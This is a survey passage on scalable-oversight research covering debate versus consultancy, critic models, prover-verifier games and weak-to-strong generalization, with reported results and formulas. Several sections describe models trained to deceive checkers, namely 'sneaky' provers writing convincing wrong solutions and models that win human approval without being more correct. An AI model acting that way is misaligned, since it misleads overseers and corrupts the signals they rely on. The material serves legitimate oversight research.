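Debate also shows the judge an argument for the wrong answer. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had 14 professional writers argue for the right answer or a wrong one to questions about long stories. Each argument came with up to three quotations. The judges, 194 online workers, saw both sides and had 90 seconds to search the story and choose an answer.

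The judges were more accurate with the quotations than with the story alone, and most accurate when they had the quotations without the arguments.

One possible reason was that the two sides hadn't answered each other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), by much the same team, added a round of counterarguments and gave a selected group of judges five minutes per decision. One question concerned an alien ship that wants to deliver its passengers unharmed. The writer defending the wrong answer suggested that the ship's masters were bounty hunters, who want their captives alive. The counterargument was that the story never mentions bounty hunters.

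Judges who saw only the story and quotations chose correctly 74.8% of the time and wrongly 17.5%, and otherwise abstained. Judges who also saw arguments and counterarguments chose correctly 72.2% of the time and wrongly 20.7%. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and it disappeared when the researchers gave judges a stronger reason to abstain if unsure. The arguments were of good quality, so poor writing probably doesn't explain why they didn't help. But people had written them in advance, so they couldn't adapt them to a particular judge's doubts. Parrish and colleagues thought debate might still help with highly technical tasks.

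### Hiding the evidence from the judge

Debate did better when the judge couldn't read the story at all. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), language models replaced the human debaters. The researchers could make a debater more persuasive by having it write several arguments and using the best one. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, because persuasion helped the side with the correct answer more than the side with the wrong one. In consultancy, judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive, because those defending wrong answers gained more.

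When the story is hidden from the judge, the judge lacks facts, and a single quotation may settle the question. A judge who can see everything may instead lack the time to read it or the skill to reason about it. Quoting the text is then less useful, and the debaters have to help the judge check an inference. Someone reviewing a million lines of code has this second problem, because they can see the whole program but can't understand it.

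*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that debate's advantage over consultancy shrinks when judges can see the text, and concludes that some of the earlier gain came from finding evidence rather than from better checking. It also describes a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues in which weaker models judged stronger ones on mathematics, code, logic and questions involving images. The gains from debate were smaller in that study, and weak or absent where nothing was hidden from the judge.

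How much debate appears to help also depends on the baseline. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compared debate with several kinds of consultancy, including double consultancy, in which the judge hears a consultant for each side but the consultants don't respond to each other.

| Format | Accuracy on easy questions | Accuracy on hard questions |
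|---|---|---|
| One consultant | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Double consultancy | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Debate beat a single consultant by nine points on both easy and hard questions. Hearing both sides accounted for almost all of the gain on easy questions and 5.3 points of it on hard ones. The remaining 3.7 points on hard questions may have come from letting the debaters answer each other.

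### A critic has to know more than the judge

Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps a judge who can already see everything. A model called the proposer solves a problem. A critic then states whether it agrees, and both argue their positions for two rounds. A weaker judge reads the problem, the solution and the arguments, and decides whether the solution is correct. In the consultancy baseline, the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

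Because the proposer here defends only its own solution, consultancy is a fairer baseline than in many earlier studies, which had consultants defend assigned answers, even wrong ones.

The researchers used 976 programming-contest problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver has to work out a rule from example grids. They scored judges by macro-F1. For each verdict, "correct" or "incorrect", the F1 score is

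2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses),

and macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. It prevents a judge from doing well by approving everything. If 70 of 100 solutions are right, a judge who approves all of them is 70% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 0.41, because the score for "incorrect" is zero.

Elasky and colleagues also reviewed samples of the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judge had checked the solution for itself. The table gives the gain from debate in points of macro-F1, on a scale of 0 to 100.

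| Debater and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy | Verdicts checked, consultancy | Verdicts checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

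In the three pairings where debate helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 points. This matters for training because each wrong solution approved rewards a mistake.

In these pairings, the critic could tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge could when it saw only the solution, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the disagreement without investigating it.

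Every debater model was better at recognizing a correct solution than at producing one, including in the two pairings where debate made no difference. Even if evaluation is easier than generation, as hoped, a critic may not help, because the judge may already be as good at evaluation as the critic.

The two conditions failed in the same pairings, so the experiment can't show which one matters more, or whether both just reflect more capable models. Elasky and colleagues treat their explanation as a hypothesis because they had only five pairings.

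The size of the gain also depended on the judge's instructions and size. The researchers originally instructed the judge to be suspicious of the proposer's defense, which hurt the first Qwen judge most in consultancy. With simpler instructions, its gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. The researchers didn't repeat this test on the puzzles. When they kept the original instructions but used a judge as large as the critic, the gain was only 3.3 points, because the larger judge scored much higher than the first in consultancy and about the same in debate.

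### One critique was nearly enough

Judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening position did about as well as judges who saw the whole debate. In the three pairings where debate helped, judges reached the same verdict in both formats 94–99% of the time. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* had also found no difference between one-turn and two-turn debates.

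A second independent consultant was no substitute for the critic either. On the programming problems, it made no significant difference to the larger Qwen judge and made the smaller one worse. Developers who want one reliable label per answer can therefore try a single critique first. These results don't settle whether longer debates are useful, because debate theory relies on many rounds to narrow a dispute until the judge can resolve it, and two rounds of speeches barely test that.

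In the successful pairings, judges who saw the critic's position scored within three points of the critic, so a developer might do about as well by skipping the judge and using the critic's verdict. The best reason to keep the judge is that a critic might mislead. But Elasky and colleagues didn't train their critics to win, so their results can't show how much protection the judge provides. A wider capability gap would make it harder for the judge to provide that protection, and Engels and colleagues (2025) found that debate succeeds less often as the overseen system gets stronger.

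### A weaker critic for a stronger model

In the pairings Elasky studied, a critic no better than the judge did not help. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses weak critics differently. A strong model answers, a weaker model comments on the answer, and the strong model decides how to use the comments when it revises. A comment such as "check the boundary case" can be useful even if the critic couldn't solve the problem.

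| Test | Strong model, one attempt | After a weak critique and revision |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 50.5% | 52.0% |
| Following detailed instructions (IFEval) | 61.6% | 72.1% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 71.7% | 75.0% |

The gain in mathematics is two more problems out of 60. Only the gain on instructions is large, and some of it may come from revising the answer, regardless of the critique. Jin and colleagues didn't report results for the strong model revising without a critique, but they did reuse critiques that had turned a right answer into a wrong one. On instructions, the strong model still did better with these critiques than alone, scoring 88.0% against 77.8% when at least one success in 16 attempts was enough. On the science questions, such critiques erased the benefit.

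They then trained the strong model to give the same answers without a critique that it would give with one. The average score on instructions rose from 61.6% to about 68.7%. On a separate set of 121 science questions, the score rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7% but fell to 39.3% by the end of training.

The training used a critique only if it was relevant and the revised answer was correct. Jin and colleagues present weak critics as a way to supervise models when reliable labels may be unavailable. But this filter requires recognizing correct answers, so the method doesn't yet work on problems that nobody can check.

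### Where the correct answers came from

In several of these studies, the correct answers were part of the method as well as the means of grading it.

| Study | Source of ground truth | Use beyond grading the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues | Answer keys | Participants saw each answer afterward |
| Saunders and colleagues | Flaws hidden by the people who wrote the summaries | None in the test with hidden flaws |
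| McAleese and colleagues | Planted bugs, and bugs that earlier reviewers found | Planted bugs guided the ratings that trained the critic |
| Parrish and colleagues, one round | Answer keys | Judges received feedback and bonuses |
| Elasky and colleagues | Hidden program tests and the puzzles' correct grids | None |
| Jin and colleagues | Automatic checks of the answers | Selected the critiques used in training |

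Elasky's protocol can run without an answer key. But Elasky recommends first checking whether the critic is better than the judge at the kind of work in question, and that check needs labeled examples. A developer could run the check on easier problems with known answers and hope that the critic's advantage carries over to harder ones.

Saunders and colleagues had the least ground truth in their main experiment, where they had to use labelers' opinions as the standard. They acknowledged that a misleading critique of a good summary might look the same as a sound critique of a bad one.

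### Training on the verdicts

More accurate verdicts should produce better models, but most of these studies measured the verdicts without training models on them. After training, Wen and colleagues' models won more approval from human evaluators but were little more correct. A judge's accuracy on a model's current answers therefore doesn't show how accurate the judge will be once the model has been trained to win the judge's approval.

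A critic might have caught the faulty programs that fooled Wen's evaluators. Training would then have rewarded programs with flaws that both the critic and the evaluator missed. McAleese and colleagues were similarly concerned that critics could remove some human biases from the ratings but introduce consistent biases of their own.

The strongest evidence that an opponent helps under this kind of pressure comes from the persuasion experiments, where more persuasive debaters helped judges while more persuasive consultants misled them. The researchers could select debaters by how often they won, without knowing which answers were right. But choosing the best of several arguments applies much weaker pressure than long training, and the judge's main handicap was that it couldn't see the text.

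McAleese and colleagues described a more direct test, which they considered too expensive to run. Developers would train one coding model on ratings that contractors gave with a critic's help and another on ratings they gave without it, then compare the code the two models write.

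## Prover–verifier games and checkable answers

A critic helps a judge examine an answer that another model has written. A prover–verifier game instead trains the model that writes the answers to produce ones a weaker model can check.

### Completeness and soundness

Prover–verifier games come from interactive proofs, which computer scientists have studied since the 1980s. In an interactive proof, a powerful prover tries to convince a limited verifier that a statement is true. The verifier doesn't trust the prover, so it accepts only what it can check.

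Suppose the statement is that a large picture contains a small blue plus sign, and the verifier has time to look at only one spot. The prover has seen the whole picture and sends coordinates, and the verifier looks there. This procedure has two properties:

- Completeness: if the statement is true, some prover can get the verifier to accept it. When there is a plus, the prover sends its location and the verifier sees it.
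- Soundness: if the statement is false, no prover can get the verifier to accept it. When there is no plus, the verifier finds nothing at any location.

Either property is easy to achieve alone. A verifier that always says yes is complete, and one that always says no is sound.

In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used a similar picture task to test whether two neural networks could learn such a procedure. Training rewarded the verifier for correct answers and the prover for getting a "yes" from the verifier, correct or not. The networks therefore cooperated on pictures with a plus and competed on the rest. They discovered the coordinate method on their own.

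### Why the order of play matters

In the theory behind this game, each network commits to a strategy, and the outcome depends on which one commits first.

If the verifier goes first, the prover adapts to it. When the verifier accepts only if it sees a plus at the location the prover sends, the prover's best strategy is to send the true location of a plus whenever there is one. Anil and colleagues proved that the stable outcomes of this version are exactly the complete and sound procedures, as long as the verifier commits to a rule before seeing the picture. Otherwise it could choose a rule that happens to give the right answer for that picture and never learn to check anything.

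If the prover goes first, the verifier learns to use whatever the prover's messages reveal. The prover's penalty on each picture is

−log p,

where p is the probability the verifier assigns to "yes". Suppose half the pictures contain a plus. If the messages reveal nothing, the verifier says 50% every time and the average penalty is log 2, about 0.69. If they reveal the truth, the penalty is zero on half the pictures and unlimited on the others. The prover therefore does best by sending useless messages. Anil and colleagues named this failure "flood-the-zone", after a disinformation tactic.

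If the prover and verifier choose their strategies at the same time, a good procedure is stable because neither network gains by changing its strategy alone. But a procedure in which the verifier ignores the prover is stable for the same reason.

Verifiers trained in the game stayed reliable even when the researchers froze them and optimized the prover's messages directly to fool them, whereas verifiers trained with a fully cooperative prover were easy to deceive.

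### Training a model to write checkable solutions

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied the game at OpenAI to grade-school math problems. They first trained a model only to get the right answer. It began solving each question in several ways, and its solutions later became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when judging heavily optimized solutions.

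In the game, the prover is a large model from the GPT-4 family and the verifier is a much smaller one that scores written solutions. The prover plays two roles, depending on its instructions. Each round has two phases:

1. The researchers train the verifier on solutions from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds, half of them correct. It learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, much as a reward model learns from human choices.
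2. They train the prover against this verifier. In the helpful role it should write correct solutions that score highly, and in the "sneaky" role it should write incorrect solutions that score highly.

A program marks a solution correct if its final answer matches the known one. Each round restarts from the original models and changes only the mix of solutions used to train the verifier, so later verifiers train on the incorrect solutions that misled earlier ones.

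The prover's reward depends on how its score compares with the average for its attempts at the same problem in the same role. In this example, a convincing solution scores 0.8 points above that average.

| Solution | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and convincing | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| Incorrect but convincing | −0.8 | +0.8 |
| Below average, correct or not | −1 | −1 |

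Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that prioritized the prover's role, helpful or sneaky, with a fixed penalty for any solution whose correctness didn't match that role. The helpful and sneaky solutions stayed easy to tell apart, and the verifier didn't steadily become harder to fool. The researchers suspect it learned to recognize the two styles instead of checking the math.

### How hard the verifier was to fool

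In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In round 1, the sneaky prover gave 5 × 9 as 36. In round 3, its arithmetic was right, but it multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three and got 75 for the father's age.

To test the verifiers, the researchers trained new provers whose only task was to fool them. They used three rewards and counted the training steps until each attack succeeded. Attacks on verifiers from later rounds generally took more steps. After the initial round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps when the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's training compute, but two of the three attacks kept working until round 4 when it had a thousandth.

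This is much weaker than soundness in an interactive proof, which holds against every possible prover. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks were far from complete.

### What people could check in 45 seconds

In the main human test, 75 contractors made 15,983 judgments, with 45 seconds for each solution and no feedback on whether they were right. They judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately in later rounds. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as those of the original model, and the prover was much better at math. The game used no human judgments, and the researchers were surprised that writing for a small model also helped people.

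OpenAI reports that this training improved the prover's accuracy only half as much as training for correct answers alone. Kirchner and colleagues call the loss a "legibility tax". Developers competing on accuracy would have little reason to accept it.

The evidence about deliberate deception is weaker. Contractors' accuracy on the sneaky prover's solutions was fairly high but fell in later rounds. These results come from a pilot study in which ten people had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue might explain the decline. If the decline is real, the game also produces a model that is better at fooling people.

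### Whether this supervises a stronger model

The game requires known answers to train the verifier and to reward the prover, but neither model needs them after training. Developers could therefore train on problems with known answers and hope the benefits carry over to other questions. Kirchner and colleagues thought a diverse set of training problems might make this work, but they used only one kind and didn't test the idea. A clear writing style seems more likely to carry over than the ability to spot mistakes, which depends on knowing the subject.

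The capability gap is usually measured in training compute, and in the main experiment the prover had about 1,000 times as much as the verifier. Training went similarly when the researchers reduced the ratio to about 60, but became unstable at 10,000. One prover answered the question about Shawna's father with a string of empty introductions and a total of $385. When the models were the same size, the verifier didn't become more robust and the solutions were hard to read, perhaps because the prover could predict the verifier's mistakes. The researchers couldn't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause of either problem.

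They varied only the verifier, so the failure at a 10,000-fold gap may mean that the gap was too wide or that the smallest verifier was too weak for school arithmetic. If the gap itself is the problem, the method will eventually fail as provers improve and human checkers don't.

Most contractors in the human test could presumably have solved the grade-school problems themselves with more time. The test therefore shows that clearer solutions help people in a hurry, but not that they help people who couldn't solve the problems at all.

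### Checkable solutions and true conclusions

A solution that passes the check can still be wrong. In Kirchner's experiments, the grading program checked only the final answer, so a solution with faulty reasoning counted as correct if it reached the right number. A learned verifier can also accept a false solution that no attack has yet uncovered.

A hand-written verifier can avoid this. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* trained a small model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove the result to a simple algorithm. A proof that 6 is the greatest common divisor of 18 and 30, for example, only needs to show that 6 divides both and that 2 × 18 − 30 = 6, since any number that divides both must also divide 6.

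*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024) reports that ordinary training produced a model that answered almost every question correctly but proved none of its answers. Training on examples of successful proofs raised the share of proven answers to 60.3%, and annotating the examples raised it to 96.7%. A sound verifier of this kind protects against any prover, however capable, but someone has to write the verifier, which requires an exact definition of a correct answer.

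Even a valid solution, like other written reasoning, may not show how the model reached its answer. This matters less in arithmetic than when the overseer wants to know why a model recommended a plan.

### Separating the solver from the explainer

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could solve a problem and another could turn its reasoning into a readable proof. They thought this might preserve accuracy. It would also avoid rewarding a model for making its own reasoning look convincing, since that reward might teach the model to hide its intentions.

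*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries this design. Developers first train a solver to answer correctly, then keep it fixed while they train a "translator" to rewrite its solutions in a checkable form. In theory, the game's stable outcomes are translators that are both faithful and checkable. An unfaithful translator could write a persuasive proof of the solver's wrong answer.

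In the experiments, solutions became easier to follow without losing accuracy, but this finding was qualitative, and human evaluation remains future work. The paper also suggests that the original legibility tax may have come partly from the setup, which gave the prover no chance to reason before writing its proof, and not just from legibility itself.

### Proofs that involve human judgment

In Kirchner's game, the prover sends one message and the verifier can't ask questions. *Neural Interactive Proofs*, by Hammond and Adam-Day, generalizes the game to several provers and proposes new protocols that neural networks could learn.

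In a classical interactive proof, a single prover can convince a limited verifier of the correct answer to any problem in PSPACE, the same class that debate covers in theory. But Chen and colleagues point out that, unlike the debate theorem, this result doesn't extend to computations that consult an outside source, such as a human expert.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) relies on the overseer's control over the execution of an AI prover, which lets the overseer return the prover to an earlier point. A classical verifier lacks this control. Barnes and her colleagues had used a similar idea for cross-examination in debate. The new work aims to reduce the number of human judgments without assuming that any prover is truthful.

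### A person as the verifier

Interactive proofs usually assume that the verifier carries out every check correctly. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) drops this assumption for a person questioning a language model. The person can ask for explanations, but only passed checks count toward accepting a claim, and one failed check is enough to reject it.

Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check done correctly, and c the lowest chance that the person does the check correctly. In the worst case, a botched check always passes, so a false claim passes with probability at most

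r = 1 − c(1 − q).

Each passed check multiplies the evidence by 1/r. The person accepts the claim once the product reaches 1/δ, where δ is the acceptable risk of error. The chance of ever accepting a false claim is then at most δ, however the model adapts its answers.

Suppose a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, which requires 100 separate conditions to hold. A person checks one condition at random each time and does so correctly 90% of the time. If only one condition fails, each check has a 0.9% chance of finding it, so r, the chance that the false claim passes a check, is 0.991. It takes 332 passed checks to reduce the risk of missing the failure to 5%. If only a fifth of the checks are random and the rest follow up on the conversation, the same guarantee takes 1,663 checks.

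Neither number is practical. A person who is 90% reliable has almost no chance of doing 332 checks correctly in a row, so a true claim is no longer guaranteed to be accepted. Checking all 100 requirements once would be less work. Obfuscated arguments pose the same difficulty, because a random check rarely finds the flaw when there is only one.

Some claims allow much better checks. To test whether C is the product of two matrices A and B, the person can choose a random list t of zeros and ones and compare A(Bt) with Ct. If C contains any error, the results differ at least half the time. If the person is as reliable as Zhang and colleagues assume, five such checks accept a wrong product at most 3.3% of the time and a correct one at least 91.1% of the time. Multiplying the matrices in full carries a risk of up to 6.2% of accepting a wrong product, because it is harder to do without a mistake.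 But these reliability figures are assumptions, and the full calculation would also have met the 5% target if it were somewhat easier.

The matrix check works because algebra makes one error visible in half of all tests. Most arguments in ordinary language have no known equivalent.

No people took part in the experiments. One language model defended an answer to a multiple-choice question and another challenged it, without the checks the theorem requires. The questions came from GPQA Diamond and the harder Humanity's Last Exam. The table shows how often the verifier accepted the prover's first answer unchanged.

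| Questions | Prover and verifier | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 66.9% | 14.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini | 54.2% | 4.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 25.0% | 32.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.5% | 36.9% |

When the researchers told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer on GPQA Diamond, Haiku accepted it in 6.1% of cases. The rate was 9.1% when they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model, but that difference could be chance. On Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted wrong answers at least as often as correct ones, even though nobody had told Sonnet to deceive it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to check the hard claims and challenged only those it partly understood.

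## Weak-to-strong generalization: the method and the 2023 results

Critics, debates and prover–verifier games all depend on a checker who can follow an explanation. In weak-to-strong generalization, the overseer only labels examples, and some of the labels are wrong. Researchers hope that a stronger model trained on these labels will learn the intended task without copying the mistakes.

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI's Superalignment team tested this and published the results in December 2023. Nobody could yet study people supervising a superhuman model, so the team had a small language model supervise a large one.

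### The experiment step by step

One of their datasets, SciQ, pairs science questions with proposed answers, and the model has to decide whether each answer is correct. The procedure was as follows:

1. Train a small pretrained model on half of the questions, with correct labels. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Have the supervisor label the other half. Its mistakes stay in.
3. Train a large pretrained model on the supervisor's labels. This is the student.
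4. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling, an estimate of how well the large model can do the task when it applies everything it knows.

The researchers then tested the supervisor, the student and the ceiling model on new questions with known answers. They summarized the result as the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

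If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the student has recovered 15 of the 30 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so PGR is 50%. A student no better than its supervisor has a PGR of 0%, and one that does as well as if it had trained on correct labels has a PGR of 100%.

PGR is a share of the gap, so it doesn't show how large the gap is. A student with 63% accuracy also has a PGR of 50% if its supervisor is at 60% and the ceiling is 66%. A high PGR also doesn't mean that the student is reliable. The student in the first example still gets a quarter of the questions wrong.

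The models came from the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much compute as pretraining the smallest.

### Why a student might do better than its supervisor

Suppose a beginner in French marks a thousand sentences as right or wrong and makes many mistakes. A native speaker given the marked sentences without instructions would probably guess that the marks are about grammar, and could then mark new sentences better than the beginner. The speaker already knows French, so the marks only have to show which of the speaker's abilities the task calls for.

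A large model has already learned a great deal from its pretraining text, so Burns and colleagues hoped that the labels might only need to elicit what it knows.

But the speaker might notice that the beginner always gets the subjunctive wrong, and could predict the marks more accurately by making the same mistake. Training favors this strategy because it rewards the student for matching the labels. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes the same failure as the human simulator, a model that reports what a person would believe.

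Amplification tries to avoid the problem by making the labels good enough that the next model should match them as closely as possible. In weak-to-strong generalization, the labels stay poor, and a student that matched all of them would have a PGR of zero. Burns and colleagues would expect plain training on unlimited data to produce that result. In practice, the student sees a limited number of examples, each at most a few times.

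### Results without any special method

The researchers first simply trained the students on the weak labels, in three settings. The first was a set of 22 existing language datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and the sentiment of a text, which they converted to yes-or-no questions. The second was chess puzzles, in which the model had to find the best move. The third was reward modeling, in which the model had to predict which of two ChatGPT responses a person had preferred.

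| Setting | Gap recovered by plain training | As the student gets larger | Most successful addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Recovery rises | Confidence loss |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, up to more than 40% across small gaps | Recovery falls | Bootstrapping |
| Reward modeling | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Little improvement | Generative finetuning |

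Students did better than their supervisors in nearly every pairing. Burns and colleagues reported that, on the language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when it learned from a GPT-2-level model. With the smallest supervisor in the study, however, the median recovery across the 22 datasets was only about 25%.

GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games by fairly strong players, so a large model could already solve many chess puzzles without further training. Some large students got worse at the puzzles after training on labels from a much weaker supervisor.

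The reward-modeling result matters most for alignment, because RLHF depends on reward models. If people are to a superhuman model what the small supervisors were to the large students, a reward model trained on their judgments may capture little of the superhuman model's knowledge. In 2023, Burns and colleagues listed among their main findings that plain RLHF would likely scale poorly to superhuman models. In the 2024 conference version, they wrote only that it may. The weaker wording fits the evidence better, because the "correct" labels were people's preferences. The test therefore measured how well a student predicted human choices, which can themselves be wrong.

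### The confidence loss

To make it easier for the student to disagree with its supervisor, Burns and colleagues added a second term to the training objective. Let f be the probability the student gives to "yes", w the probability the supervisor gave, and f̂ the student's own verdict rounded to 0 or 1. The objective to minimize is

loss = (1 − α) × CE(f, w) + α × CE(f, f̂).

CE, or cross-entropy, is a standard penalty that is smallest when the student's probability equals the target. The first term pulls the student toward the weak label and the second toward its own verdict. Together they act like a single target of

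(1 − α) × w + α × f̂.

Suppose the supervisor rates an answer 30% likely to be correct and the student rates it 90% likely. Plain training pulls the student down toward 30%. With α at 0.75, the value the researchers used for the largest students, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 82.5%, which is close to the student's 90%. The weight α starts at zero and grows over the first fifth of training, so the student has some time to learn from the labels what the task is.

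The second term reinforces the student's confident mistakes as much as its confident right answers, so it can only help if the student is right in most of its disagreements with the supervisor. The student could also minimize this term by answering "yes" to everything. Burns and colleagues prevented this by setting the cutoff for rounding so that exactly half of each batch of examples counted as "yes". Half was about right because they had balanced the datasets themselves. With other datasets, a developer would have to estimate the share from the weak labels. They consider this adjustment practical only for questions with a few possible answers, though they found that it made little difference in most cases.

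With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. In a talk a few days before publication, Burns gave the example of a supervisor that was right a little over 60% of the time and a GPT-4 student that reached more than 80%. He said the method produced large improvements on about three-quarters of the datasets. In the OpenAI announcement, Burns and colleagues wrote that the resulting model performed somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

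The students improved mainly by copying fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. In a few of the most successful cases, a student's answers matched the correct answers, which it had never seen, more often than they matched the labels it had trained on. But the method slightly hurt smaller students, did little where the gap between student and supervisor was narrow, and didn't work on ChatGPT preferences. The researchers tried many other standard techniques, such as adding random noise to the labels or training on rephrased questions, and found little or no benefit.

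### Smaller steps and unlabeled text

Bootstrapping replaces one large jump in model size with several small ones. A small model labels data for a slightly larger one, which labels data for a larger one, and so on. Researchers had long discussed this as a way to align superhuman models. Burns and colleagues tried it on chess, with two intermediate models between the supervisor and the final student. Each step used 50,000 new puzzles, and only the first model in the chain trained on correct moves.

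In chess, accuracy kept rising with bootstrapping as the student grew further beyond its supervisor, whereas it stopped improving with plain training. Bootstrapping produced only small gains on language tasks and none in reward modeling. The researchers thought this made sense because chess was the only setting where plain training recovered less of the gap as the gap widened. In the other settings, crossing several narrow gaps was no easier than crossing one wide gap.

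For reward modeling, the researchers used generative finetuning. Before giving the student any labels, they trained it to predict the text of the ChatGPT conversations, including responses that people had disliked. This was meant to bring out the student's knowledge of such conversations so that it could learn more from the weak labels. PGR improved by about 10 to 20 points, even when the ceiling model received the same extra training.

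The practice didn't directly reveal any preferences, but people or stronger models had written some of the responses, so the text may still have helped the student in ways a real overseer couldn't. Even with this method, the student remained far below its ceiling.

### Learning the supervisor's mistakes

When the gap between student and supervisor was wide, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell before the student had seen all the data once, because it learned the task before it learned the supervisor's errors. If the researchers stopped training when accuracy on the correct answers peaked, PGR was about 15 points higher on the language tasks than at the end of training, and about 5 points higher in reward modeling. They called this cheating, since someone who had the correct answers wouldn't need a weak supervisor. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong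 Generalization* (2025), a later theoretical paper, also advises against training for too long on weak labels.

Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did. This surprised Burns and colleagues, because a larger model should fit any set of labels more easily. Pretrained models seem to have trouble reproducing the errors of smaller models.

The researchers then varied the kind of error in the labels while keeping their accuracy the same. In one experiment on SciQ, they built supervisors whose answers the student could reproduce exactly, and the student hardly outperformed them. In another, they flipped correct labels at random, and the student did much better than its labels because random errors contain no pattern to learn.

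When people supervise models, their errors are often systematic, as they were in Wen's study. If a strong model can predict these errors, the results with random errors are weak evidence of how it would generalize.

Burns and colleagues also found some direct evidence that weak labels bring out knowledge the student already has. They used correct labels to train a simple classifier to read answers from the student's internal state. The classifier reached 72% accuracy on the original student and 78% after the student had trained on weak labels. Training the whole student on correct labels gave 82%. The weak labels had made the right answers easier for the classifier to find, even where the student's own answers were wrong.

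### Imitation saliency

Burns and colleagues named two major ways their experiment differs from people supervising superhuman models, and both could make the results look too good.

The first, imitation saliency, concerns how easily the student can predict its supervisor. Future models will probably have learned from large amounts of human text and be very good at predicting what people will say, including their mistakes. The students in the experiment had no comparable practice at predicting small language models. Copying the supervisor may therefore be much easier for a superhuman model than it was for GPT-4.

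The researchers tested an extreme version by ending each question with the supervisor's verdict, a remark that the answer was correct or incorrect. The student could then imitate the supervisor just by repeating the remark.

| Training | Usual PGR | PGR with the supervisor's verdict in the question |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | About 20% | 0.2% |
| Confidence loss | About 80% | 4.6% |

The 4.6% is an average over tasks that varied widely, and the confidence loss still helped on several of them. Predicting a person will also never be as easy as repeating an answer printed in the question. But the study's best result almost disappeared when imitation became trivial, so the 80% is not a forecast of how much people could elicit from a model that understands them well.

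### Pretraining leakage

The other difference is pretraining leakage. GPT-4's pretraining data probably included questions much like those in SciQ, along with good human answers, which may be why the student recovered so much of the gap. A superhuman model's most useful knowledge wouldn't appear in any text people had written, and may be harder to elicit.

Some evidence suggests that the language tasks were easy in this way. On many tasks, showing the largest models five correctly labeled examples in the prompt worked about as well as training them on correct labels.

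To rule out leakage, Burns and colleagues turned to images. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the students were DINO models, which had learned from pictures without ever seeing a label. AlexNet was right on 56.6% of the images. The larger DINO model reached 64.2% with AlexNet's labels and 74.9% with correct ones, so it recovered

(64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6) ≈ 42%

of the gap. A smaller DINO model recovered 58%. Generalization beyond the supervisor therefore doesn't require labeled examples in the pretraining data. But the categories were ordinary objects and animals that people recognize easily, so the experiment doesn't show that a weak supervisor can elicit a concept no person has.

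In a related experiment, the researchers trained models only on easy chess puzzles, with correct moves, because people might be able to label easy examples correctly but unable to label hard ones at all. The models improved on the average puzzle, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than before, or slightly worse. An overseer who could check only the easier puzzles would have missed this failure, which suggests that hard cases deserve separate attention.

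### Choosing a method without an answer key

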